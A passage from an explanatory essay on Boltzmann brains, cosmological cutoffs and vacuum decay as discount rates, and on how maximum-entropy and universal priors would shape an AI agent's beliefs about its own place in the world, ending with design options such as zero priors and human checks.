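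In the paper's most generous version, the mind can choose the laws of physics, as long as entropy never decreases, and it starts with a gigabyte of memory whose contents it knows. It can now make some measurements, but the second law prevents it from ever becoming sure of more than a gigabyte's worth of order in the whole universe. At room temperature, that much order could supply enough energy to lift a mosquito by about a thousandth of a millimeter.

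This mind could not plan a meal, but it could still decide what to write in its own memory. If it valued an internal reward signal, it would have something to plan for, and the argument does not limit its plans to the next second.

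## Can cosmology shorten the future of an agent that is not a Boltzmann brain?

Cosmology could shorten an ordinary agent's future, but not by enough to affect plans on human timescales. Two of the ways to keep Boltzmann brains from dominating carry this risk. One is a cutoff, which some physicists argue must be a real end of time. The other is vacuum decay, which would destroy the agent along with the space where the brains would have formed. On the usual estimates, an agent that fully accepted either idea would put its risk at about one in five billion per year, or less.

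### Running into the cutoff

In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues imagine observers who look at their watches twice, at 1 o'clock just after birth and at 2 o'clock just before death. Wherever the cutoff falls, some observers have seen 1 o'clock but not yet 2 o'clock, so the count includes more sightings of 1 o'clock than of 2 o'clock. If the count determines the probabilities, an observer who has seen 1 o'clock has some chance of never seeing 2 o'clock. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time can end between the two.

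You might expect these interrupted lives to become a negligible share of the total as the cutoff moves later. They don't, because the number of observers grows exponentially. Suppose that the number of births before time t grows as e^(γt) and that everyone lives for a time Δt. The people who have died by time t are those born before t − Δt, so the share still alive at the cutoff is

1 − e^(−γΔt)

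which doesn't depend on t. If the number of births so far doubles in each lifetime, half of all the people ever born are alive at the cutoff, whether it comes after ten doublings or ten million. Freivogel notes that if the population grew more slowly than exponentially, this share would shrink to zero and physicists could ignore it.

In scale-factor time, γ is about 3 because volume grows as the cube of distance, so an observer's chance of escaping the cutoff halves each time the volume of space doubles. With the expansion rate and amount of dark energy that astronomers had measured when the paper was written, the volume doubles in about 3.4 billion years, and the average time left is 5.0 billion years. These figures are close to those of Bousso and colleagues, who give 3.3 billion years for a 50% chance that time will have ended and an average of 5 billion. For the causal patch, they give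 3.7 and 5.3 billion years. Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which is another form of the youngness problem.

Bousso and colleagues argue that the cutoff defines what can happen instead of taking a sample of it. They are answering the objection that the interrupted lives are an artifact of where the count stops. They compare two imaginary civilizations. In one, births eventually stop and everyone lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everybody at once. If you stop the count before either event, the records look identical, and both include people who have seen only 1 o'clock. You need the complete history to know whether any of them will die early. But an infinite universe has no complete history from which to calculate proportions, which is why they don't treat the cutoff as a sample.

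### The sleepers

A puzzle that Alan Guth described to Bousso and colleagues helped prompt their paper. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (Guth and Vanchurin, 2011) presents a version with two subjects. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which subject will nap for a minute and which for an hour. A subject wakes up without knowing how long he has slept. How likely is it that he had the short nap?

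The natural answer is one half, but the cutoff gives a different one. Suppose that experiments like this take place throughout the multiverse and that the number started so far grows ninefold in 59 minutes. If 1,000 experiments had started by an hour before the cutoff, 9,000 had started by a minute before it. The count therefore includes 9,000 people who have woken from short naps and only 1,000 who have woken from long ones, so the subject should be 90% sure that his nap was short. If the growth factor is Z, the odds are Z to 1 and the probability is

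Z / (Z + 1)

Now suppose he goes back to sleep without learning the answer, and both subjects are awake again just over an hour after the toss. The count then includes equal numbers of each, so his probability returns to one half.

This makes sense if time can end, because some of the long sleepers never wake up, so waking is evidence of a short nap. Olum compares this to a heart patient who is equally likely to have a minor problem or a very severe one, where few patients survive surgery for the severe one. A patient who wakes up in the recovery room should think the problem was probably minor.

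Guth and Vanchurin accept the odds but deny that time has to end. They compare the cutoff to an upper bound N on the whole numbers. About half the numbers from 1 to N are too large to double without exceeding N, however large N is. Yet every whole number can be doubled, because N is only used to calculate a proportion and disappears when you take the limit.

They also reject the claim that the cutoff defines what can happen. A rule for getting from each number to the next defines all the whole numbers, even though there is no largest one. In the same way, a starting state and the laws of physics could define an endless multiverse before anyone chose a way to count its contents. On this view, every sleeper wakes. The odds change because people report short naps sooner than long ones, which changes the order in which the reports are counted, and the order affects proportions in an infinite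 set.

Guth and Vanchurin call this effect time-delay bias, and they concede that some physicists may find it offensively counterintuitive. It would be far too small to notice under the scale-factor cutoff. At the present rate of expansion, a difference of 59 minutes would shift the odds from even by about two parts in 10^14.

### A discount rate without an end of time

The cutoff can work like a discount rate even if time never ends. Suppose one of the sleepers makes a bet with the experimenter, to be settled when he wakes. He will pay her $1 if his nap was short, and she will pay him $9 if it was long. If a short nap is nine times as likely as a long one, he breaks even on average. But the experimenter stays awake and sees an even chance of receiving $1 after a minute or paying $9 after an hour. For her, the bet is fair only if money grows ninefold in the 59 minutes between those times.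 Guth and Vanchurin prove more generally that you can find the break-even point of such a bet by assuming an interest rate equal to the growth rate of the multiverse.

An agent that ranked its options by their total payoff under the scale-factor cutoff would therefore discount the future as if time might end. But no agent has to rank them that way. In Guth and Vanchurin's example, a bettor whose rent is due an hour after the toss cares how much money he will have then, and he can calculate the odds for that moment. They add that the bias toward youth affects you only if you are unsure how old you are. It doesn't change your chance of being alive at 90, and you can value your later years as much as you like.

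### Later answers

Olum rejects both sides. Not knowing how to calculate probabilities in an infinite universe is no evidence that ours is finite, even though a universe with an end would be finite and would have no measure problem. Someone who wanted a finite universe could equally well conclude that inflation is not eternal, or that we live in a simulation that will run out of computing power.

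Olum also describes what a planner should do if regions of the universe really did end. In his example of the tiger and the two doors, suppose that nearly all the regions with an unlocked front door will end before you can reach the house, while most of the others survive. You should run to the back door, even though the front door is probably the unlocked one now, because the tiger doesn't matter if your region ends. This applies the rule for the runaway train to time, and it implies that an agent threatened by the cutoff should plan for the case in which it survives.

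The sleepers' puzzle also arises without an ordinary cutoff. In *Watchers of the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) propose counting whatever one eternal "watcher" encounters on a path that survives collapsing regions and passes into new ones. Expansion tends to carry the watcher away from any long process before it finishes, so the watcher encounters more beginnings than ends. Garriga and Vilenkin say that every known measure, including their own, has this kind of trouble when events last about as long as the universe takes to expand. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) instead treats the puzzle as an argument against geometric cutoffs and calls the conclusion that time will end "highly counterintuitive".

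Another response is to reject one of the assumptions that Bousso and colleagues list, that probabilities are defined as frequencies. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) instead assigns prior probabilities to when our bubble formed and which vacuum inflation started in. Under this approach, no boundary has to fall within anyone's lifetime.

Guth and Vanchurin have the better argument about whether time must end, because they only need to show that an endless universe is consistent with the cutoff. They admit that they don't explain why a boundary that corresponds to nothing physical should determine anyone's probabilities, and that a real end of time would explain it. So an agent might reasonably give some credence to time ending, but using the cutoff doesn't require it to.

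### Inferring that the vacuum will decay

The second threat comes from rejecting theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) argue for rejecting them, and Carroll would give them a prior of nearly zero. An agent that rejects these theories has to believe that something prevents the brains from dominating. If it also believes that dark energy is constant, that de Sitter space produces brains, and that it should count all the observers who ever live in one expanding region, it has to conclude that our vacuum will decay soon in cosmic terms. Page (2006) calculates in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* that, under these assumptions, the universe has at least an even chance of decaying within 19 billion years.

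The agent can avoid this conclusion by giving up any of those beliefs. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (Page, 2007) lists eleven possible "incantations to ward off Boltzmann brains", and fast quantum decay is only one of them. Different counting rules also allow far more time. Under the scale-factor cutoff, for example, our vacuum has about e^(10^66) years. According to *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space* (2008), the other measures not yet ruled out set the same kind of limit. *Vacua Morghulis* (2016) gives a limit of about e^(10^92) Hubble times if the concern is whole Boltzmann Earths. Decay that slow would not affect any plan.

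Fast decay would also require a coincidence. Bubbles would have to form at a rate between Page's minimum and about a thousand times that, since a faster rate would make it surprising that we appeared as late as we did. Page considered a mechanism in which the rate depends on the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical partner of the graviton. *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009) reports that this mass would have to be right to within about 0.6%, and that even the need for observers doesn't explain such precision.

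Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in theories with domination, 0.001 in fast decay and 0.099 in everything else that would prevent domination. If it rules out domination and rescales the rest, its credence in fast decay rises tenfold, but only to 0.01. It would have to expect an early end only if it had already ruled out nearly all the other ways of preventing domination.

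### The yearly discount

The conversions and comparisons here are the writer's own. Carroll's figure of 10^(−8) per century for the chance that a bubble reaches the Earth is equivalent to 10^(−10) per year. Page calculates that the slowest decay that would keep Boltzmann brains from dominating gives a present risk of about 10^(−11) per year, which later rises about fifteenfold. Page expresses the present risk as an expected seven deaths per century in a population of seven billion, although either everyone would die or no one would.

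Under the scale-factor cutoff, the yearly risk of time ending is three times the expansion rate, or about 2 × 10^(−10). Page's minimum decay rate eventually approaches this value too, because decay has to keep pace with the growth of space.

| Risk | Chance per year | Time until a payoff loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of time, scale-factor cutoff | 2 × 10^(−10) | 3.3 billion years |
| Vacuum decay, Carroll's figure | 10^(−10) | 7 billion years |
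| Vacuum decay, Page's slowest rate | 10^(−11), rising later | 19 billion years |
| Vacuum decay, Page's fastest rate | 8 × 10^(−9) | 86 million years |
| Impact of a ten-kilometer asteroid | about 10^(−8) | 70 million years |
| Death by lightning, for one person in the United States | about 6 × 10^(−8) | 12 million years |
| Death from any cause, for a young adult in a rich country | about 10^(−3) | 700 years |

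The figures for the familiar risks are rounded, and the last column assumes that these risks and Carroll's figure stay constant. The asteroid is the closest comparison to a bubble, because a bubble would leave nobody to inherit a person's savings, whereas someone killed by lightning may have surviving heirs. Even Page's fastest rate is slightly below the asteroid risk.

The possibility that time will end should reduce the value of a million dollars expected in thirty years by less than one cent. Like an ordinary risk of death, such risks don't produce the reversals that come from suspecting that you are a Boltzmann brain.

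The risks start to matter for goals that lie billions of years ahead. Suppose a civilization could use a store of energy now or wait a billion years and get 15% more out of it. At a risk of 2 × 10^(−10) per year, the later use has a weight of 0.82. Its value is then 1.15 × 0.82 = 0.94 times that of using the energy now, so the civilization shouldn't wait. At Carroll's rate of 10^(−10) per year, the weight rises to 0.90 and the value to 1.04, so waiting is better. For a goal 10^14 years away, roughly when the last stars will burn out, the weight at Carroll's rate is e^(−10,000).

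That last figure applies only to an agent that is certain of the risk. If c is its credence that the risk is real and r is the yearly rate, the weight of a payoff after t years is

w(t) = (1 − c) + c × e^(−rt)

which never falls below 1 − c. With the credence of 0.01 from the invented example, fast decay would never reduce the weight of any payoff by more than 1%, even trillions of years from now.

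## Which priors would keep an agent from concluding that it is a Boltzmann brain?

A prior that favors short descriptions would keep an agent from concluding that it is a Boltzmann brain, because an orderly past gives a compact description of the agent's memories and a random fluctuation does not. If the prior instead treated every possibility as equally likely, the agent would reason as if it were a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contained none. But nobody can exactly compute a prior that favors short descriptions, and how well it works depends partly on the language used for the descriptions.

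### Treating every possibility as equally likely

A maximum-entropy prior spreads credence evenly over all possible states of the world, so it seems the most neutral choice. In an appendix to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland argue that an agent with this prior reasons like a Boltzmann brain whatever world it is in. They give four versions of the argument, each giving the agent more to work with.

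Suppose an agent initially knows nothing and considers every rule equally likely. It is trying to learn a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and it has seen 4 become 4, 8 become 8 and 11 become 11. There are 19^16 rules that fit these observations, and for each of the 19 possible answers, 19^15 of them turn 0 into that answer. The agent therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, whereas most people would guess that 0 becomes 0. The same happens with any other observations, so the agent never has a reason to expect past order to continue.

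More experience doesn't help. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures born with random rules of this kind. Each day, a creature survives only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's question. After three days, all the survivors have answered three questions correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Evolution could produce good learners only if the starting population already favored some rules over others.

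Next, suppose the agent knows the laws of physics but not the state of the universe. If it considers all states equally likely, its beliefs describe a universe in equilibrium. The entropy of these beliefs is at its maximum and, by the second law, can't decrease, so they keep describing equilibrium however orderly the universe really is.

In the third version, the agent can even choose the laws, as long as entropy never falls. You might expect it to look at its surroundings and record what it sees. Take one bit of memory and one bit of environment, written in that order. The agent considers all four combinations equally likely, and copying the environment into the memory changes them as follows:

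00 → 00, 10 → 00, 01 → 11, 11 → 11

Four possible states have become two, so the entropy has fallen by one bit, which the second law forbids. If the agent knew that its memory contained a 0, only 00 and 01 would be possible at the start. They would become 00 and 11, so the entropy would stay the same. A real instrument clears its memory by releasing entropy into surroundings that can absorb it, but this agent has no reason to believe such surroundings exist.

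Finally, the agent gets the gigabyte of known memory, which lets it make some measurements but not learn enough to plan even a simple task, such as a meal. It infers only the least structure that its readings require, for the same reason that the smallest fluctuations are the most common. It would not infer a galaxy from seeing a few thousand stars, as an astronomer does.

Wolpert and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the entropy of the early universe as well as today's. Ebtekar and colleagues also reject this remedy, because nobody observes either entropy directly. They show convincingly that a maximum-entropy prior makes learning impossible. That result alone doesn't make the number of Boltzmann brains irrelevant, since an agent with a better prior might still have to count them.

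### The universal prior

The universal prior, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, assigns probabilities to computer programs instead of states of the world. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, with a coin toss supplying each bit. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, counting only the bits the computer reads before it has printed x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most of the sum.

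*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) compares the prior probabilities of three sequences. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have a high prior probability, because very short programs can print them. The results of a thousand coin tosses have a much lower prior probability, even though the sequence is a thousand times shorter, because the simplest way to describe them is to write them all out.

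Solomonoff induction means starting from this prior and updating by Bayes's rule. Suppose, for example, that an agent has seen only 1s and that only three programs, whose lengths are invented here, could be producing them.

| Program | Length after three 1s | Length after twenty 1s | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 |
| Print 1 up to now, then 0 forever | 18 bits | 18 bits | 0 |
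| Copy a series of coin tosses | 5 + 3 = 8 bits | 5 + 20 = 25 bits | 1 or 0, equally likely |

After three 1s, coin tosses are the best explanation, and the probability that the next digit is 1 is about 0.60. After twenty, the program that copies coin tosses has needed an extra bit for each 1, and the probability is about 0.996, whereas a maximum-entropy prior would still give 0.5. Nearly all of the 0.004 probability that the next digit is 0 comes from the program that switches to 0s, which fits the data as well as the program that never switches and is only eight bits longer.

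### Where the observer is

A very short program can generate a universe that contains everything. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the example of the binary numbers written one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

This sequence contains a complete record of our universe. If only the length of the program mattered, this would be the best theory in physics. But you can't use it to predict anything until you know where in the sequence you are, and specifying the place takes as many bits as the record itself. For example, 10110101 is the 181st number in the sequence, and writing 181 in binary takes the same eight digits. Hutter notes that a universe of random bits, which he compares to Boltzmann's fluctuating universe, has the same defect.

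Hutter therefore considers a theory complete only if it includes the observer's location. One program generates the world, a second extracts the observer's experience from it, and Hutter prefers the pair with the smallest total length. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents this as the solution to a "fatal flaw" in multiverse theories, which allow so many universes that they predict very little.

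In an ordinary world, locating an observer takes far fewer bits than describing the laws of physics. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever formed, so 75 bits are enough to identify the Sun if stars are numbered by date of formation. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person from seven billion. Hutter guesses that a program for all of known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. On this accounting, placing the Earth third from the Sun instead of at the center of the solar system adds 3 bits to an observer's location.

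### The cost of a fluctuation

The following count is the writer's own illustration. The figures for physics and the address come from Hutter, and the size of a brain's contents, 10^16 bits, comes from De Simone and colleagues. The other figures are invented. Suppose that a tenth of what you remember follows from the rest once you know how the world works, because objects keep falling and the same faces keep reappearing.

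| | Ordinary history | Random fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 160,000 bits | 160,000 bits |
| Star, planet and person | 111 bits | none |
| Program that reads a brain | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| The brain's contents | 9 × 10^15 bits | 10^16 bits |

You can find the fluctuation by searching for a brain with exactly these contents instead of giving its location, but then you have to write out the contents in full. The description of the ordinary history is about 10^15 bits shorter, so that history gets about 2^(10^15) times as much weight.

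The invented tenth makes little difference. A rival theory could leave out the physics and the reading program, since coin tosses can produce the same contents. The ordinary history would still be shorter if the world's regularities saved more than about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, which is smaller than many digital photographs.

You could also pick out a fluctuation by its address. Suppose that the universe contains N brains with random contents. An address for one of them takes about log₂ N bits, so each brain has a weight of about 1/N. About one brain in 2^(10^16) matches you exactly, so the number of matching brains is N × 2^(−10^16), and their combined weight is

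N × 2^(−10^16) × (1/N) = 2^(−10^16)

This equals the weight you get by writing out the contents, and it doesn't depend on N. Doubling the number of brains doubles the number of addresses that lead to your memories but also makes each address one bit longer. Your address as an ordinary observer doesn't get longer, because it starts from the big bang, and you live soon afterward however long the universe lasts.

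The universal prior therefore conflicts with the indifference principle, since it gives more weight to observers who are easier to locate. In universe B it gives each brain a weight of about e^(−10^122). A bias against being deceived would have needed the same discount, but here the discount follows from a general rule about descriptions rather than from a wish to exclude the brains.

An agent with this prior can believe both that it lives in universe B and that it is ordinary, without the instability that worried Carroll. Its orderly experience doesn't count against universe B either, because the same short address leads to that experience in universe A. Page also relied on the variety of fluctuated experiences, but he gave all observers equal weight and so reached the opposite conclusion about such theories.

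With this prior, the possibility of being a random fluctuation would have no noticeable effect on how an agent plans if it acts on its own credences. The prior does not help an agent that sums payoffs over all its copies.

Giving more weight to short addresses has an odd consequence in simpler cases. Suppose two duplicates wake up in identical rooms of a huge hotel, one in room 1 and the other in room 738,512. The larger number takes about 20 bits to write, so if room numbers are the shortest addresses available, each duplicate should be almost certain of being in room 1. This conclusion is hard to accept, which supports Builes's view that neither place is simpler for you to be in when both are occupied. Anyone who rejects this reasoning for the hotel needs a separate reason to accept it in cosmology.

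### Müller's 10^90 brains

Müller applies the universal prior to experience directly. An observer's state is a string of bits that contains everything in the observer's memory and present observations, conscious or not. If the state is x, the chance that the next bits are y is

P(y | x) = P(xy) / P(x)

where P is the universal prior, rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to 1.

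Suppose Bob remembers a rich life on an orderly planet, and the universe also contains 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his state. On the planet, Bob's next experience will be an ordinary one, z. Each brain will next have a strange and disordered experience, y. If you simply counted the copies, you would judge y to be 10^90 times as probable as z.

Müller instead considers each possible way of locating an observer in Bob's state. Its weight depends on how long it takes to describe and how likely it is to produce that state:

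weight = 2^(−length of the description) × P(Bob's state, given the description)

One way to locate a brain is to search the universe more or less at random for any observer. This takes few bits to describe, but the chance that the observer it finds is in Bob's state is minute. A search specifically for a fluctuation in Bob's state is certain to succeed, but its description has to contain the whole of that state. The weight is tiny in both cases. A short description is enough to locate the Bob on the planet, and his history makes his state far more likely, so z is more probable than y, and the figure of 10^90 does not enter the calculation.

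Müller has proved only some of this. One theorem concerns any regularity that a program can check and that could always hold for one more step. If such a regularity has held in every state so far, the chance that it fails next approaches zero, quickly enough that the chances at all later steps add up to a finite number. The argument about Boltzmann brains also relies on a conjecture, which Müller calls reasonable, that what a world does to an observer's body is a poor guide to what the observer will experience if describing that world and the observer's place in it takes many more bits than describing the observer's state. The model also assumes that observers never forget anything.

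The mathematics is separate from Müller's philosophical position. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, holds that you are a pattern of information that isn't located in any world, and that an external world merely appears to surround you, because the probabilities make that likely. On this view, asking whether you are Bob or one of the brains is meaningless, since they all contain the same pattern. *Realism about the external world* compares the question to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right. You can meaningfully ask only what you will experience next, and the universal prior gives the actual chances of each possible experience.

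A realist, who believes that observers are parts of an external world, can use the same mathematics as a rule for setting credences. The result is then less reassuring, because the prior gives each brain a reason to expect order but doesn't make that expectation true for more of them. If the 10^90 brains exist and reason by this prior, they all wrongly expect an ordinary next moment, and only Bob is right to expect one.

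### McQueen's objections

Müller wrote *Realism about the external world* with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist. The paper is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find exactly where they disagree. McQueen raises two objections, and Müller answers them in the last part of the paper.

McQueen asks what Müller's probabilities apply to. If they apply to a lasting self that moves from one state to another, a relative's self might make the improbable move into the state of a disintegrating brain while you are talking to them. You would notice nothing, but it is unclear who would then be talking to you. There would also be a definite number of selves, whereas Müller's argument depends on there being no such number. If a self is instead only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them. McQueen thinks this can only be continuity in a physical world,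 which Müller's patterns lack.

Müller answers that the theory needs only states, not lasting selves. Physicists also disagree about what quantum probabilities mean and still use them successfully. But Müller concedes that the comparison is limited, because physicists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment in front of witnesses, and nobody can test the chances of a private experience that way.

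The other objection concerns Boltzmann brains directly. Müller's 2019 paper describes an insect crawling across the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain enough information to make a fall predictable, even if the insect isn't aware of the edge. McQueen points out that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might also carry traces of the chaos around it. Disintegration would then be predictable, so the prior would make it probable. Müller could define the brain's state to exclude these traces, but McQueen thinks that would be ad hoc. You might also be in a state that contains such traces without knowing it.

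Müller replies that a typical fluctuation has nearly as much entropy as it can have while still containing the brain. The total entropy is then close to the sum of the parts:

S(brain and surroundings) ≈ S(brain) + S(surroundings)

When this holds, neither part contains much information about the other. So almost no Boltzmann brain would carry traces, even unconscious ones, of what is about to happen to it. The shortest description of its next experience would be a list of its bits, which makes that experience very improbable. An ordinary brain contains a lot of information about its surroundings because it has interacted with them for years.

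This answers the claim that a typical brain could predict its particular surroundings, but it doesn't quite show that disorder is improbable. The rest of the argument is the writer's own. A hundred bits of noise can take 2^100 forms. If noise is coming, each form has a probability of 2^(−100), but these probabilities add up to 1. Disorder is therefore improbable only to the extent that it takes extra bits to specify that the noise starts now.

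That number of bits may be small. A program could generate your ordinary life up to this second and then switch to noise, like the program that prints 1s and then switches to 0s. If you are 34 years old, you have lived for about 2^30 seconds, so specifying the present one takes about 30 bits. If the instruction to switch takes another 50 bits, the chance of disorder in the next second is about 2^(−80), or 10^(−24).

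That is still negligible, but it is far larger than the 2^(−10^15) chance for a purely random fluctuation. Chen's alternative to a low-entropy past is a fluctuation that reproduces what such a past would have left behind, and it has a similarly short description. The universal prior therefore counts much less against Chen's hypothesis than against a brain with random contents.

The theory assigns chances to an observer's complete state, but people have access to only part of theirs. McQueen and Müller agree that the general question of how someone with partial access should predict what comes next remains open.

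### Limits of the universal prior

No program can compute the universal prior, because it would have to determine which programs eventually print a given sequence, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. For any computable substitute, there is another predictor that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite. If the data happen to follow the second predictor, the first will continue to predict less accurately than the second indefinitely.

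The prior also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. Changing the machine multiplies each probability by a factor that stays within fixed limits however long the sequence is. With enough data, predictions from different machines agree, and Müller's theory includes only the predictions that hold for all of them. But an agent predicting the next second has only the data it already has, so its prediction may still depend on the machine.

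If a machine had a built-in instruction for switching to noise that took 5 bits instead of 50, the chance of disorder in the next second would rise to about 2^(−35). Over a year, that is roughly one in a thousand, about a young adult's annual risk of death. A machine could even have your exact memories built in. A fluctuation with those memories would then take only a few bits to specify, and the ordinary history would lose its advantage. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof that, for any probability distribution you choose over sequences of any fixed length, some universal prior matches it.

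Ebtekar and colleagues respond by choosing a machine with access to all the agent's information, such as its software, its files and the internet. They prove that another predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction on this machine only if that predictor contains information about the data that the agent lacks. This is a good reason to use such a prior for most purposes.

But the result helps less with Boltzmann brains, because the information an agent already has includes its memories. If the computer can look these up, neither a program for an ordinary history nor one for a fluctuation needs any bits to specify them, and the 10^15-bit difference in the illustration disappears. The agent can still compare a program that extends the patterns in its memories with one that produces noise, but both may be fairly short. The proof limits the agent's total loss over a whole sequence of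 predictions, but it doesn't limit how wrong the agent can be about the next one.

The universal prior also penalizes large universes, because it takes more bits to locate an observer in one, but Hutter calculates that the penalty is slight. Ten times as many stars would add only about 3.3 bits. By the same arithmetic, picking out our vacuum from the 10^500 that string theory may allow would take about 1,660 bits, or 1% of Hutter's estimate for physics. A long future also adds few bits, because you can write the lifetime of universe B in a few symbols. The prior also avoids Hartle and Srednicki's mistake about Jupiter. You can specify the Earth in 3 bits whether or not anyone lives on Jupiter, so you learn almost nothing about Jovians from being human.

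An infinite multiverse is harder to deal with. Like a cosmological measure, the universal prior gives a definite answer even when there are infinitely many observers of each kind, because the total weight of all addresses is finite. But the answer depends on which pocket universes have short addresses. That depends on the reference machine and on how you number the pockets, so the choice of a machine replaces the choice of a cutoff.

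### Do trained models have a prior like this?

Researchers have some evidence that neural networks tend toward simple rules, but nobody has shown that they approximate the universal prior in general. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The proof shows that a large network picked at random from those that fit the training data is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much smaller network could compute. But a small network is only similar to a short program, and engineers find networks by gradual adjustment, not by picking them at random. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the tendency extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training.

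Other researchers have tried to teach networks the prior directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated data by running random programs for a limited time, then trained a network on it to approximate Solomonoff induction on whatever sequence it was reading. In 2026 Cowsik and colleagues extended the method by letting the generator of programs evolve along with the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain why such networks do well on new sequences, since a network could fit all its data and still produce any output for an input it had never seen. The networks must have had some useful bias before training, and researchers don't yet know how close that bias is to a universal one.

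These studies test how well a network predicts data, not what it concludes about its own place in the world. Even if a language model's predictions closely followed the universal prior, it would have learned from human writing, including arguments for the indifference principle, and it could reproduce those arguments when asked whether it was a Boltzmann brain. An agent that plans by reasoning in words might then act on those arguments instead of the prior.

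## What else could designers do, and what would it cost?

Designers could rule out the troublesome cosmologies, change the agent's decision rule, change its values, or have people check its strangest conclusions. Changing its values would give the most protection with the least downside, provided the agent has nothing to gain by altering its own memory. Giving the troublesome cosmologies a prior probability of zero would be the riskiest choice, because no evidence could correct it. Uncredited calculations and assessments below are the writer's own.

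Designers would still need these safeguards even if they could compute and use a universal prior. The main guarantee in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* covers only predictors that can hedge by giving probabilities. If a predictor has to commit to 0 or 1 each time, some sequence makes it wrong every time, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence. An agent choosing between actions has to commit in the same way.

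### Why an agent would ask where it is

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so it may contain copies of her, and she has to consider how many there are and which one she is.

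Designers could try to build an agent like Alexei, which would never wonder whether it was a Boltzmann brain. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way. But Alexei also never considers that he might change or that his parts might fail, and a real machine needs to consider both.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent like Emmy might need three kinds of belief: what she knows about herself by introspection, what she thinks the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Here, "the universe is like universe B" is a belief about the universe, and "I am one of its Boltzmann brains" is a bridging hypothesis. A designer can interfere with either belief, or leave both alone and change how the agent acts on them.

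### A prior of zero

Designers could apply Carroll's remedy by giving the agent zero credence in every theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate. The agent could then never conclude from cosmology that it was a fluctuation. This would protect even an agent that sums payoffs over all its copies, because a universe it gives zero credence adds nothing to the sum.

Carroll also allows a prior "very close" to zero, which is a very different design. According to a standard result in *Embedded Agency*, there is a limit to how much worse an agent's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it considers. If the hypothesis has a prior of q, the limit is

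log₂(1/q) bits

where each bit means that the agent gave half as much probability to what happened as the hypothesis did. For a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, so a modest amount of evidence can overturn it. For a prior of zero, there is no limit.

An agent that acts on its own credences would be safe with a prior of one in a million, at least until strong evidence raised its credence. An agent that sums over its copies would need a prior below about e^(−10^122), and overturning that would take about 10^122 bits of evidence. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a human brain holds about 10^16 bits, so any prior low enough to make the second agent safe would be too low for evidence to correct.

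In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned about this kind of mistake. He imagined an AI that assigns a prior probability of zero to the universe being infinite. No observation could change its mind, so some of its decisions could be foolish. Bostrom expected moderate differences between priors to matter little in the long run, because enough evidence would bring the agents' beliefs together. He worried about a prior so extreme that the AI could never learn some important truth, even though it reasoned well enough about everything else to be powerful.

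Bostrom noted that many proposed priors, including those based on program length, likewise assign zero probability to any universe that no computer could simulate. *Embedded Agency* defends the universal prior because its predictions stay close to those of the best computable predictor, even if the universe isn't computable. But the known guarantees for AIXI's actions require the true universe to be among its hypotheses. When it isn't, an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, or the agent may get causes and effects wrong.

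If an agent rules out a theory, evidence for that theory can raise its credence in another explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent can trust its records even in a universe like B, as a universal prior would allow. It gives a credence of one in a million to the theory that someone has tampered with its instruments, and nearly all the rest to fast vacuum decay or changing dark energy. Then a long series of experiments produces results that have a probability of 0.9 under a theory with domination, 0.5 if someone tampered with the instruments, and one in a billion otherwise. An agent that had given domination a prior of 0.01 would now be almost certain of it. An agent that had given it a prior of zero, to avoid doubting its own memories, would be 99.8% sure of tampering and would distrust the people who maintain its instruments.

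The agent also has to work out which theories to exclude, which requires a definition of an observer. The details of the definition rarely matter in a finite universe, but in an infinite one the agent needs a measure too. It then has to decide whether anything happens in the de Sitter vacuum. That depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent could give ΛCDM a prior of zero under one interpretation and a high prior under another.

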